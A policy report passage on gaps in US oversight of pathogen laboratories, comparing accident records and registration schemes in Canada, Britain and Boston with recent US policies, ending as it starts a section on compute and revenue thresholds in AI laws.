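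The cases that are discovered are also unlikely to be typical. Harper found the Reedley laboratory because its operators were careless about plumbing, and a more competent operator would be harder to find. The known illegal sites may therefore be fewer and worse run than the unknown ones.

A deliberate search gives better information than a chance find. After the smallpox discovery, NIH searched its other laboratories and found more select agents in places not registered for them, including a very old bottle of ricin. Because NIH knew which rooms it had searched, it could in principle work out how many of them contained something they should not. A university could do the same with its own freezers. But no one has a list of places to search for illegal laboratories, or for lawful ones that no agency has asked to register.

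## What accident records can say about uncounted laboratories

Any extra danger in an unregistered laboratory would come from the lack of safeguards that usually go with registration, such as inspections and a duty to report accidents, and not from its absence from the register itself. A laboratory outside the federal programs may voluntarily take the same care as a registered one, or may work with microbes that are easier to control.

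To find out whether accident rates differ between counted and uncounted laboratories, a researcher would have to compare laboratories that do similar work and report their accidents equally fully. Existing US records do not allow that comparison, because the official ones come almost entirely from laboratories that a federal program oversees.

### Who has to report an accident

Two groups of US laboratories must tell a federal biosafety program about accidents. Registered holders of select agents must report any theft, loss or release. The health and agriculture departments then tell Congress each year how many of these notifications they received and what kind, as two 2002 laws require, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). Institutions subject to the NIH Guidelines must report accidents with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids to NIH.

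Nobody else has an equivalent duty. A privately funded company, for example, does not have to tell any federal biosafety program if a technician inhales yellow fever virus.

The select agent figures are the most complete. In 2024, the 230 registered entities sent the Federal Select Agent Program 273 reports of releases, none of which led to illness. They also reported nine losses and no thefts. One entity recovered its missing material, and the other eight losses were record-keeping errors.

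Reports used to be much rarer. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* states that CDC received 639 release reports from 2004 to 2010, or about 91 a year. Eleven involved infections, with no deaths and no spread to other people. The 2024 figure is three times the earlier average, probably because laboratories now report more of their minor accidents, partly because the departments adopted the clearer definition of exposure that GAO had asked for in 2009. It seems unlikely that laboratories became three times as accident-prone while infections fell.

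### Collections of known cases

Other researchers have gathered cases from journals, news stories and released documents, which can cover accidents at laboratories with no duty to report them. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) reports 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes.

About 81% of those infections involved pathogens in risk group 2, the second-lowest of four classes that rank microbes by risk. Laboratories usually handle these pathogens at BSL-2. One salmonella outbreak linked to US teaching and clinical laboratories accounted for 109 of the 309 cases. The infection count is therefore weak evidence about high-containment laboratories.

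The escapes are more relevant, since 12 of the 16 involved risk group 3 pathogens. In the worst, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, infected 10,528 people with brucellosis in 2019. Blacksell and colleagues also count releases that stay inside the building, so the list includes the smallpox vials in Bethesda, which infected nobody. Fifteen of the 16 escapes occurred at research institutions or vaccine plants, many as well known as CDC, and the location of the other is unknown.

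In *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) looked for events involving pathogens that someone could use as a weapon or that need similar safeguards. Their 71 events include deliberate attacks and accidents in state weapons programs as well as research accidents. Some involved microbes that are not select agents. In 2003 a shipment of West Nile virus exposed 50 Federal Express workers in Columbus, Ohio, and at about the same time three people at a research organisation in Seattle caught tuberculosis without developing symptoms. These cases show that accidents happen with pathogens that are not select agents, but they are too few to show how often.

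The totals depend heavily on how thoroughly researchers search. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice as many as the earlier review. At the earlier review's rate of about 14 a year, three more years would have added fewer than 50, so most of the 403 additional cases probably came from a wider search.

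### Why the records undercount

People who have accidents often have reasons to keep quiet. Manheim and Lewis point out that staff may be blamed even if they took every precaution, laboratories may lose funding, and governments have reputations to protect. They call their list of accidents a "generously underestimated lower bound" on the US rate, and think it may be even less complete for other countries.

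Their comparison of sources supports this. A 2019 review of medical papers had found only three of their 71 events. The Sunshine Project's freedom of information requests revealed many accidents missing from the select agent reports for the same years. Those reports also omitted several US accidents that were already public.

Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* describes places where staff must record accidents in a ledger or computer system but nobody reports them to national officials. Some laboratory infections also go unrecognised because doctors often cannot tell whether a technician with tuberculosis or COVID-19 caught it at work or elsewhere.

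The cases that come to light are also unrepresentative. Williams, Lewis and colleagues argue in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a chapter in a World Bank volume, that accidents of intermediate severity are overrepresented in the record. Mild infections go unnoticed, while the origin of a large outbreak is hard to prove and those responsible have strong reasons to hide it. Accidents are also more likely to be recorded in open countries, and when the victim could hardly have caught the disease elsewhere.

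These problems affect registered laboratories too, but they are probably worse for a private company that has no duty to report accidents. Its scientists may not publish, and a freedom of information request will reveal an accident only if the company has told a public body about it.

### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of accidents would not show how dangerous laboratories are, because a rate also requires the number of laboratories:

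accident rate = accidents in a year ÷ laboratories operating that year

Williams and colleagues cite a rate of 1.73 events a year (71 events over 41 years) from Manheim and Lewis. That rate would double if the world had twice as many laboratories, even if each one were just as safe.

Suppose a country's officials know of 1,000 laboratories and 20 accidents in a year. The accident rate appears to be 2 per 100 laboratories. If the country actually has 2,000 laboratories and those 20 accidents were the only ones in any of them, the true rate is 1 per 100.

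But if only the known laboratories report, the 20 accidents give no information about the other 1,000. The table shows three possibilities.

| Safety of the 1,000 uncounted laboratories | Their accidents | All accidents | Rate per 100 across all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accidents at all | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| As safe as the counted laboratories | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Three times as dangerous | 60 | 80 | 4 |

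The official record shows 20 accidents in every case. Doubling the number of laboratories can therefore halve the estimated rate, leave it unchanged or double it, depending on how many accidents went unreported.

The US select agent program has counts of both the entities it regulates and their accidents, but the public case collections do not have both numbers. Dividing the accidents in those collections by the number of registered laboratories would be a mistake, because some of the accidents happened in unregistered laboratories.

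### Canada's incident rate

Canada can calculate a national exposure rate because every facility that handles pathogens in risk group 2 or above needs a licence and must report its accidents. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures that year and 1,052 active licences, or 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences. The exposures affected 132 people and led to one confirmed and two suspected infections.

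The rate was 61.5 in 2023 and averaged 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The 2024 rate was not statistically different from the average, and Tran and colleagues think better reporting may explain part of the rise. The public health agency had spent several years teaching laboratories how and when to report. The system also collects incidents in which nobody was exposed. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) reports 355 of these for 2016 to 2022, almost as many as the 361 confirmed exposures.

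A licence is a crude unit for measuring the rate because a large hospital laboratory may count the same as a company with three scientists, and the agency does not collect data on workforce size. The rate also mainly describes lower-containment work, since 975 of the 1,052 licences were for risk group 2 and only 73 for risk groups 3 and 4.

Higher-risk pathogens accounted for 27 of the 75 pathogens identified in the 2024 exposures, but dividing 27 by the number of risk group 3 licences would give a misleading rate. Staff often worked with a culture on an open bench before they knew that it contained a higher-risk pathogen, so some of those exposures may have happened in laboratories licensed only for risk group 2.

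Comparing countries is harder still. The 273 US release reports work out at 1,187 per 1,000 registered entities, almost 18 times the Canadian rate. But the Canadian figure includes only exposures that investigators confirmed, and a US entity may be a whole university with several high-containment laboratories, so the difference does not mean that US laboratories are 18 times as dangerous.

Canada's figures also exclude accidents at unlicensed laboratories, and nobody can estimate how many accidents licence holders fail to report. But a lawful laboratory working with these pathogens, including a company's, should have a licence, so Canada's denominator includes the kind of private laboratory that US records miss.

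### A model of outbreaks from laboratory leaks

Tieman and colleagues' outbreak model, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, combines each country's leak potential with data on travel between countries from 2011 to 2016. It bases leak potential on the floor space and regulation of a country's BSL-4 and BSL-3+ laboratories, and does not use accident rates.

For each country with such a laboratory, the model starts an outbreak with 1,000 infected people and follows it for 30 days. The disease spreads like SARS-CoV-2. The model then weights each outbreak by the country's share of the world's leak potential:

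probability that the pandemic began in country *c* = *r*<sub>c</sub> ÷ (sum of *r* for all countries)

Here *r*<sub>c</sub> is the country's leak potential. Laboratories with no floor-space data received the geometric mean for BSL-4 laboratories, even if they were BSL-3+. Countries without a score for their rules received the average score.

India had 30% of the infections, followed by the United States with 11% and China with 6%. When Tieman and colleagues used a more contagious, longer-lasting disease instead, 24 of the 30 highest-ranked countries stayed in the top 30, but their order changed considerably.

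These percentages apply only if a pandemic has already begun in a laboratory, so they don't measure how likely that is. The model assumes that risk rises in proportion to floor space, though Tieman and colleagues acknowledge that a larger laboratory might be safer per square metre because it can afford better equipment.

Uncounted laboratories would change countries' shares of the leak potential only if they made up a larger proportion of laboratory space in some countries than in others. If the true floor space were double the known figure everywhere, every *r* would double and the shares would stay the same. If it were double in only one country, and that country had started with 10% of the leak potential, its share would rise to about 18%. The model cannot be used to test this for most of the US laboratories in question, because it leaves out ordinary BSL-3 laboratories.

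### The case that pathogen work is already well regulated

Many virologists reject the idea that their field lacks oversight. *Virology under the Microscope* (Goodrum, Lowen and colleagues, 2023), a statement by a large group of working virologists, describes several layers of oversight in the United States. Biosafety committees that include local community members review genetic work with pathogens, and occupational health services look after the staff. At the time, federal funders also reviewed the rare experiments that might make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic, and many journals screened the resulting papers.

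This is a fair description of work at a large university with federal grants. More review would also have drawbacks. Seven of the same virologists describe them in *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* (Lowen, Casadevall and colleagues, 2023), a response to proposals from a federal advisory board to extend the strictest reviews to all pathogens. They give the example of microbes that lose virulence in the laboratory unless scientists pass them through animals. A vaguely worded rule might require federal review of that routine step. Delays could slow vaccine updates, and poorly funded institutions might give up microbiology.

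The American Society for Microbiology's *Nearer the Bench Than the Beltway* reports that two experienced laboratory directors think responsibility should stay with the people who run the laboratories. David Franz commanded the US army's infectious disease institute, and James Le Duc directed the Galveston National Laboratory. They note that leaders of high-containment laboratories have long managed dangerous research safely. A manager who sees the work every day may well notice a bad habit before a visiting inspector does.

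It is also reasonable to argue that pathogens off the select agent list are mostly less dangerous, because the list includes nearly all the viruses that BSL-4 laboratories are built to study. But some unlisted microbes can kill laboratory staff. In the collection by Blacksell and colleagues, three of the seven people infected with *Neisseria meningitidis*, a cause of meningitis that is not a select agent, died. None of the 28 people with *Brucella* infections died, although three *Brucella* species were on the list for years. Three in seven probably overstates the danger of meningitis bacteria, since journals are more likely to report a death than a recovery.

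The virologists' account is also weakest for privately funded work. The committee and funding reviews depend largely on federal money, and journals receive only what scientists submit. According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, many experts consider the risk of an escape low, especially where rules are well developed and strongly enforced. A company outside the federal biosafety programs does not meet that condition. Lowen and colleagues themselves agreed with the advisory board that the research covered by these policies should face equivalent oversight "regardless of funding source". They mainly objected to reviewing too many experiments, and that objection does not conflict with knowing where the laboratories are.

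### Privately funded work

No US record shows whether privately funded laboratories have more or fewer accidents than others. Some companies hold select agents and report their releases, but the program's 2024 summary does not break the 273 reports down by type of owner. Even if it did, the breakdown would cover only companies that inspectors already visit. Gryphon Scientific's work on the size of the private sector could eventually help provide the denominator for an accident rate, but there would still be no accident reports for the numerator.

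Canada has the best evidence on companies. From 2016 to 2023, its private industry averaged 11.5 exposures per 1,000 licences a year, compared with 106.9 for universities and 106.5 for hospitals. *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) found that only 100 of the 1,058 people affected from 2016 to 2024 worked in private industry.

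Companies may be more careful, do less hazardous work or have fewer staff per licence. They may also report less. If they reported only their worst accidents, an unusually large share of the people affected should have become infected. Four of the 100 people affected (4%) did, compared with 32 of the 958 in other sectors (about 3%). That is no sign of selective reporting, but four infections are too few to rule it out.

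The Canadian figures suggest that private laboratories are not especially accident-prone. They are weaker evidence about US companies that work with unlisted pathogens and without federal money. The Canadian companies needed a licence and had to report their accidents, and those rules may partly explain their low accident rate.

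## Registers that work elsewhere and proposals to close the US gap

Canada can compare accidents at companies and universities because it licenses both. Its law applies to anyone who works with pathogens above the lowest risk group, regardless of who funds the work. Britain has a lighter rule that requires employers to notify a regulator before they start work. Boston issues permits to high-containment laboratories within the city. The main US policies of 2025 and 2026 tighten the rules for institutions that receive federal money but don't change them for most privately funded laboratories.

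### Canada's licensing system

Canada's *Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* (2009) bars anyone from knowingly possessing, using, storing, producing or transferring a human pathogen without a licence from the health minister for that activity. The Act came fully into force in December 2015 and covers individuals as well as organisations. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada strengthens oversight and security* (2026) includes vaccine development by drug companies and quality control in the food industry among its examples of regulated work.

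In Canada, the risk that a microbe poses determines whether a laboratory needs a licence. The minister keeps a public registry of pathogens, not laboratories, but working with an unlisted microbe also requires a licence if it falls into risk group 2, 3 or 4. Taking *Brucella* off the US list released some laboratories from federal inspection, but the same deletion in Canada would release none unless the bacteria also stopped meeting the definition of risk group 2.

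The Act does not apply to pathogens in their natural environment, including those inside a patient, or to authorised medicines that contain them. Regulations under the Act also exempt some laboratories from the licence (Government of Canada, 2015). The number of licences is therefore lower than the number of places that ever handle an infectious sample.

A Canadian licence names the holder, a biological safety officer, the facility, and the pathogens or risk groups it covers. It lasts up to five years for risk group 2, three for risk group 3 and one for risk group 4, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Licensing program*. Applicants who intend to do research must also submit a plan for managing biosafety across the institution. The minister can suspend or revoke a licence, with immediate effect if the danger is serious and imminent.

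Companies held 523 of the 1,052 Canadian licences active in 2024, almost exactly half. Tran and colleagues also list 221 academic licences, 166 for hospitals and two for "do-it-yourself" biologists who work outside any institution. Companies made up 17% of entities in the US select agent register that year. The shares are not directly comparable, because most Canadian licences are for risk group 2 and the US list covers far fewer microbes. But the Canadian figures show how much pathogen work companies do in a country that requires them to declare it.

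The number of licences does not equal the number of rooms. One licence for risk group 2 can cover a broad area of an organisation. Licences for risk groups 3 and 4 apply to a defined laboratory space, so the 73 licences for those groups are the better guide to the number of high-containment sites.

### Inspection and cost in Canada

The Public Health Agency of Canada's Centre for Biosecurity issues the licences and inspects the holders. Its inspectors visit every facility with risk group 3 or 4 pathogens at least once per licence term, or every one to three years. They choose risk group 2 facilities partly by risk and partly at random. The agency's *Evaluation of the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act and Regulations Framework* (2022) found that inspectors could reach only 6% of risk group 2 licences a year. At that rate, visiting every holder once would take more than 16 years.

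The centre spent between C$8.1 million and C$9.7 million a year from 2016–17 to 2019–20. That is roughly C$8,500 to C$9,700 per active licence each year, including computer systems and security clearances. Spending rose to C$41.8 million in 2020–21 because of the pandemic. Taxpayers pay these costs because the agency charges nothing to issue, amend or renew a licence.

The evaluation is positive about the results, but its evidence on safety is thin. It concludes that the risk of accidental or deliberate release has decreased, but also says it was too early to judge how far the centre had reduced accidental releases. The agency's own audit office wrote the evaluation and relied on earlier consultations by others. The evidence on compliance is better. In 2019–20, licence holders met the agreed deadlines for correcting 98% of the problems that inspectors found, up from 82% in 2017.

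The evaluation also identified a gap at Canada's equivalent of BSL-4, the highest containment level, where the country had never licensed a private laboratory and the agency was still working out what national security risks one would bring. Since the start of the pandemic, more than 30 facilities had approached the centre about building new laboratories for risk groups 3 and 4, compared with one or two every five years before.

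Parliament tightened the Act in March 2026. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Amendments to the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act* lists a residency requirement for licence holders and safety officers, higher penalties for some offences, and a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Licence holders must now report when there are reasonable grounds to "suspect" an incident, where the Act previously required grounds to "believe" one had happened.

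### Britain's notification duty

In Britain, an employer must notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, before using a biological agent from hazard groups 2, 3 or 4 at a site for the first time. The *Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002* require at least 20 working days' notice. The employer must give the address, the name of the agent, the results of a risk assessment and the planned precautions. Work may not start until HSE acknowledges the notification. An employer that later starts using a different agent from hazard group 3 or 4 must notify HSE again.

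Britain's notification scheme is "not an approval system", according to the guidance in HSE's *CBA1*. HSE can ask for missing information, but its acknowledgement does not certify that a laboratory is safe. The scheme is therefore a register with a waiting period, not a licence like Canada's. A laboratory that only diagnoses disease does not have to notify HSE of work with microbes in groups 2 and 3, unless that work is likely to multiply or concentrate them, so a hospital that grows tuberculosis bacteria from patients' samples would have to notify.

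Genetic modification has a separate scheme. According to HSE's *What work with GMOs requires notification?*, an organisation must notify HSE of its premises before it first makes or uses a genetically modified organism there. The duty covers even work of negligible risk and applies regardless of funding, unlike NIH's rules, which apply only to institutions that receive NIH money.

Because of these duties, a British minister can answer when asked how many high-containment laboratories the country has, which no US official could do when GAO asked in 2007. In March 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked for the number of laboratories at containment levels 3 and 4, which correspond to BSL-3 and BSL-4. Sherlock (2025), in *Laboratories*, replied for the government that nine premises had been notified as operating at level 4, and another 221 premises, belonging to 204 organisations, at level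 3. The minister added that each of the premises might have several laboratories.

The CSET search of published papers found only five British institutions with BSL-3 laboratories. Even with better search terms, a publication count was unlikely to find most of those 204 organisations. An older country profile from the National Academies, which counts rooms, lists about 600 BSL-3 laboratories in Britain, of which private companies ran around 75. Nobody has an equivalent figure for private laboratories in the United States.

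### Boston's permits

Boston introduced its scheme after an accident at a registered laboratory. Three researchers at Boston University had caught tularaemia, and the university did not tell the city's health commission until six months after the first two infections, according to The Scientist's *Boston to regulate research*. Local activists opposed the university's plan for a new high-containment laboratory, and a lawyer for one group argued that no comprehensive federal or state program covered BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories.

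The Boston Public Health Commission's *Biological Laboratory Regulation* (2006) requires "any entity" that operates or proposes to operate a laboratory at BSL-3 or above to obtain a permit. The requirement therefore depends on the containment level itself, which no federal rule uses as a trigger. The commission's *Biological Safety* confirms that research laboratories at these levels still need a permit every year, as do laboratories that work with recombinant DNA at BSL-2 or above.

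Boston University's *Appendix O* summarises a permit holder's duties. The holder's biosafety committee must include at least two community members with no connection to the institution, hold a public meeting each year, and send the city an annual report on its members and minutes. The laboratory must follow the NIH Guidelines and the federal biosafety manual, which makes both binding on privately funded companies in Boston. Farland's *City of Boston Biological Safety Regulations and Laboratory Oversight* (2014) explains that the commission also coordinates with the fire, police and ambulance services.

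Boston requires permits for high-containment laboratories, which shows that a US authority can license them without waiting for Congress. But the requirement applies only within the city, so a company can avoid it by renting space in another town.

### A rough comparison with the US register

The Canadian and British figures also give a crude estimate of how much the US register misses. The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada and five times as many as Britain. Canada has 73 licences, and at the same number per person the United States would have about 600 high-containment sites. Britain has 230 premises, which would scale to about 1,100. The select agent register had about 177 entities with BSL-3 laboratories in 2024.

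This suggests that several hundred US sites may be outside the register. The estimate is weak because the number of laboratories per person may differ between countries, and because licences, premises and registered entities are different units. Many of the extra sites would probably be hospital and public health laboratories that grow tuberculosis bacteria, rather than companies. Still, the comparison doesn't depend on any US list, unlike researchers' estimates from US papers and old registration figures.

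### The 2025 executive order

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It mainly concerned gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a microbe a new or stronger property, and it suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments of this kind. LegisTrack, a website that summarises federal documents, reports that the order gave the White House science office, OSTP, 120 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on risky research.

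A second instruction gave OSTP 180 days to develop a strategy to govern, limit and track dangerous gain-of-function work and other high-consequence research done without federal money. Tracking this work would have been a step towards the knowledge GAO had wanted from a single responsible entity. However, the order covered experiments rather than laboratories, so a company growing ordinary yellow fever virus would have had nothing to report.

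The 180 days ran out around the start of November 2025. The replacement policy came out in July 2026, about ten months late, and still described privately funded research as something a working group "will" explore.

### The 2026 policy on high-risk research

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research meets the definition if it could have significant negative consequences for society and has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, or recreating an extinct one. The definition covers any microbe or toxin that can cause harm, whether or not it is on a list.

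The policy covers some privately funded work. An institution that receives federal money for life sciences research must check all its life sciences research against the definitions, whoever pays for each project. Every year it must tell its main federal funder about any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research that others fund. The funder passes the information to the White House. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

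A drug company paid for the horsepox experiment of 2016. If a federally funded US university planned the same experiment now, its scientists would have to consider whether recreating the virus met the policy's definition. If it did, the university would have to report the project, but the policy would not forbid the company to pay for it.

A company that did the experiment in its own laboratory without federal money would have no duty at all. Under the policy, such institutions are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may affect their eligibility for federal funds and contracts later. A company that doesn't hope for either has very little reason to comply. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by US entities would require further legislation.

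The policy's main limitation for counting laboratories is that it produces a record of experiments rather than facilities. Its definition of life sciences research includes money for building or renovating BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, but it does not require anyone to list those buildings. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review bodies.

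Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports concern among infectious disease and biosafety experts that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. That concern is an objection to banning experiments, but it is a weak argument against registering the laboratories where scientists might do them.

### NIH's draft biosafety policy

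NIH's draft policy would do more for ordinary laboratories. *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the NIH Guidelines with a policy for biomedical research involving all biohazards, including unmodified microbes that cause human disease, toxins, prions, and genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants. NIH published the request on 19 August, with comments due by 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

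The change would remove the current Guidelines' condition that research involve recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. The other condition, NIH funding, would remain in a slightly broader form. The policy would apply to an institution that receives any NIH funding and would cover its other biohazard research too.

Under the draft policy, a university's tuberculosis laboratory would gain the most oversight. The university's biosafety committee would have to review the laboratory's work with unmodified bacteria, and NIH would have to approve the first move to a lower containment level. The university would also have to report any BSL-3 incident to NIH, including a potential exposure. A laboratory that only diagnoses patients would still not be covered, because the policy applies to research.

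The draft would also require each institution to submit a written assurance that it will comply. NIH would have to approve the assurance, which would last four years. Instead of sending NIH a committee roster every year, institutions would post a current one on their own websites. According to an NIH comparison table, the assurance must include information about the institution's policies and procedures, but the table does not mention a list of high-containment laboratories or routine inspections. The assurance is closer to a licence than today's registration is, but it would cover the institution's system of oversight and would not count its laboratories.

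Accident records would improve because institutions would have to post all incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. Today, anyone who wants the reports must file a freedom of information request. CITI Program, a training provider, says a proposed centre would analyse the data. Researchers would still need the number of laboratories to calculate an incident rate. NIH could get that number by adding one question to the assurance, asking how many BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories the institution runs.

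NIH acknowledges that its reach over institutions it does not fund is limited, and it has asked the public how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. It can offer them guidance and templates, but it has no grants to withhold if they do not comply.

### The illegal laboratories bill and a national agency

Members of Congress responded to Reedley with H.R. 5747, the Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025. After the discovery in Las Vegas, six House members from both parties asked House leadership for an immediate hearing and markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Office of Rep. Kevin Kiley, *Rep. Kiley Urges House Leadership to Advance Bipartisan Bill*). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

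Kiley's office says the bill would strengthen federal oversight of "highly pathogenic agents and high-containment laboratories". The bill could cover privately funded laboratories, because a statute can bind people who take no federal money. How many it covers would depend on the duties it creates. Counting the laboratories would require a duty to register, because tighter rules on sales would produce only records of buyers.

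The broadest proposals would apply one standard to all work with dangerous microbes. *One Risk Architecture, Not One Giant Rulebook* (Lingenfelter, 2026), a blog essay, argues for a common minimum standard of "same hazard, same minimum expectations". Every institution that does meaningful research with biological hazards would have to assess risks, train staff, keep records of serious incidents and report those that could affect the public. Review would become more independent as the possible harm grew. The essay sets out principles but does not estimate the cost of applying them.

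A national biosafety agency is one way to enforce such a floor. It could be a modest body like the one GAO proposed, which would evaluate laboratories across the government, or a regulator like Canada's Centre for Biosecurity, which has different legal powers. A new agency that took over the existing rules would cover only the laboratories those rules already cover. Like CDC, it would not know about a company that has an unlisted pathogen and no federal money. Canada's centre knows about such companies because the Act requires them to apply for a licence.

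### What would change for the four laboratories

The table applies each scheme to the four invented laboratories from the start of the report. For the foreign and local schemes, it treats each laboratory as if it were in the scheme's jurisdiction. It leaves out the executive order, which created no duties for privately funded laboratories, and H.R. 5747, whose effect would depend on its final text.

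| Scheme | University with *Francisella tularensis* | University with tuberculosis bacteria | Private company with yellow fever virus | Clandestine store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's licence | Licence and inspections | Licence and inspections | Licence and inspections | Illegal without a licence |
| Britain's notification | Must notify | Must notify | Must notify | Illegal if an employer uses the pathogens without notifying |
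| Boston's permit | Annual permit | Annual permit if at BSL-3 | Annual permit if at BSL-3 | Illegal if it runs a BSL-3 laboratory |
| 2026 federal policy | Must check for dangerous experiments | Must check for dangerous experiments | Encouragement only | No practical effect |
| NIH's draft policy | Committee review extends to unmodified bacteria | Committee review and incident reports for the first time | No effect | No effect |

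The two federal policies in the table add oversight where some already exists. The university with *Francisella tularensis* has a certificate, inspectors and guards, and would gain another review. The tuberculosis laboratory would come under federal biosafety rules for its unmodified bacteria, but NIH would still not list its address or inspect it. Neither policy would count, license or inspect the company.

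If the company took federal money, such as a single NIH grant, the draft policy would cover its yellow fever work even if investors paid for that project. A company that wanted to avoid the rules could turn the grant down. Funding conditions therefore work well for universities, which can rarely afford to refuse grants, but poorly for a company with enough capital.

### Cost and delay

The health department objected in 2009 that new reporting rules might burden private laboratories and would need federal money. Canada spends C$9.7 million a year on its system, which scales to roughly C$80 million for the US, with about eight times the population. Canada's system also licenses risk group 2, which accounts for 93% of its licences, so a US register limited to BSL-3 and BSL-4 should cost much less. One that only collected forms, as in Britain, should cost even less.

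The burden on laboratories is harder to estimate. Neither country charges a fee for these registrations. The University of Glasgow tells its staff that HSE does not charge for notifying biological agents, although HSE does charge for genetic modification, starting at £538 for premises with the lowest-risk work. The larger burden is staff time. Some Canadian licence holders complained of extra paperwork, and some had to prepare for separate inspections by the public health and food agencies.

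*Evidence of meeting #20 for Health in the 45th Parliament*, on openparliament.ca, records Canadian officials telling members of parliament that they had no assessment of how the 2026 amendments would affect universities, hospitals and research centres. The health department's finance chief had no estimate of compliance costs to hand. Another official promised a cost-benefit analysis when the detailed regulations followed. The missing estimates are a fair reason to doubt that a US register would be cheap for laboratories.

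ABSA International (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, urged NIH to check where its new policy would duplicate or conflict with existing rules. NIH's draft partly addresses this by allowing research overseen by another federal agency to proceed under that agency's approval. A universal register could likewise accept a select agent certificate in place of a second form.

Canada's agency has issued basic licences with little delay. Risk group 2 licences took an average of 17 business days in 2017–18 and 41 in 2019–20, and the agency met its 80-day target every time. Security clearances were late more often. Fewer than half met the agency's deadline in 2017–18, although 92% did two years later, and one applicant waited seven months. Those clearances apply only to the small group of pathogens most suitable for weapons. A US register would not need them, because the Select Agent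 Program already vets the staff who handle such agents.

Licensing need not stop laboratories from responding to an outbreak. Canada's agency issued 26 risk group 3 licences for SARS-CoV-2, and 25 of them amended licences that laboratories already held. A government that knows where its spare BSL-3 laboratories are can also ask them for help.

### A list as a target

A list of every high-containment laboratory could help a thief or terrorist choose a target. The added risk is small for BSL-4 laboratories, since nearly all of them have websites. It could be greater for a little-known company with a valuable collection of pathogens.

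A government can keep a register without publishing it. Canada's surveillance reports give totals by sector and risk group, and the British minister's answer gave numbers of premises. The Canadian minister may share confidential business information with other governments and outside advisers for certain purposes, but usually only after they agree in writing to protect it. Holders of higher-risk licences need a second form of identification to log in to the agency's system. The list could still be stolen, but so could the select agent register, which covers the pathogens a terrorist would be most likely to want.

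Keeping a register secret prevents neighbours and independent researchers from checking whether a particular building is on it. Boston's compromise is to have community members on each committee and a public meeting every year. Residents can learn what a laboratory does without the city publishing its floor plans or freezer inventory.

### Deliberate concealment

Someone who hides a laboratory will not apply for a licence, and even lawful businesses sometimes fail to notify regulators. In 2025 British courts fined two companies £35,000 and £52,000 over a high-containment laboratory in Devon that each had run at different times. HSM's *Companies fined following failures at high-containment facility* (2025) reports that both had worked with dangerous organisms, including the bacterium that causes typhoid fever, without notifying the Health and Safety Executive in advance, as the law required.

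The case also shows that a universal duty to notify is useful even after officials find a laboratory, because failing to notify was itself an offence. In the Reedley case, by contrast, none of the counts against the operator concerned the pathogens. In Canada, knowingly keeping most of those pathogens without a licence would probably have been an offence, whatever the owner meant to do with them.

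Canadian inspectors also have powers that the CDC told Reedley officials it lacked. With some limits, they may enter any place where they reasonably believe someone is doing regulated work, whether or not it is licensed. They can open containers, take samples and test them, and an unlabelled vial would be a reason to do so.

These powers help only after someone has raised a suspicion. Neither Canada nor Britain knows how many laboratories have failed to apply or notify, so their registers provide good evidence about lawful laboratories but little about hidden ones.

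## Which AI developers current and proposed laws leave out

In Canada and Britain, whether a laboratory must make itself known to regulators depends on which microbes it handles. Most US and European rules on advanced AI depend instead on how much computing a developer used to train its model. The US state laws also consider the developer's revenue in the previous year. These rules mostly require developers to publish or report information. Neither the state laws nor the European Union's AI Act requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

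### The compute line and the revenue line

California, New York and Illinois use the same two tests in almost the same words. The first is training compute, the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains or starts to train a frontier model is a "frontier developer".

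The second test is money. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. If *C* is training compute and *R* is that revenue, then

frontier developer: *C* > 10²⁶

large frontier developer: *C* > 10²⁶ and *R* > $500 million

The compute total includes later training as well as the original run. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would have exceeded it alone.

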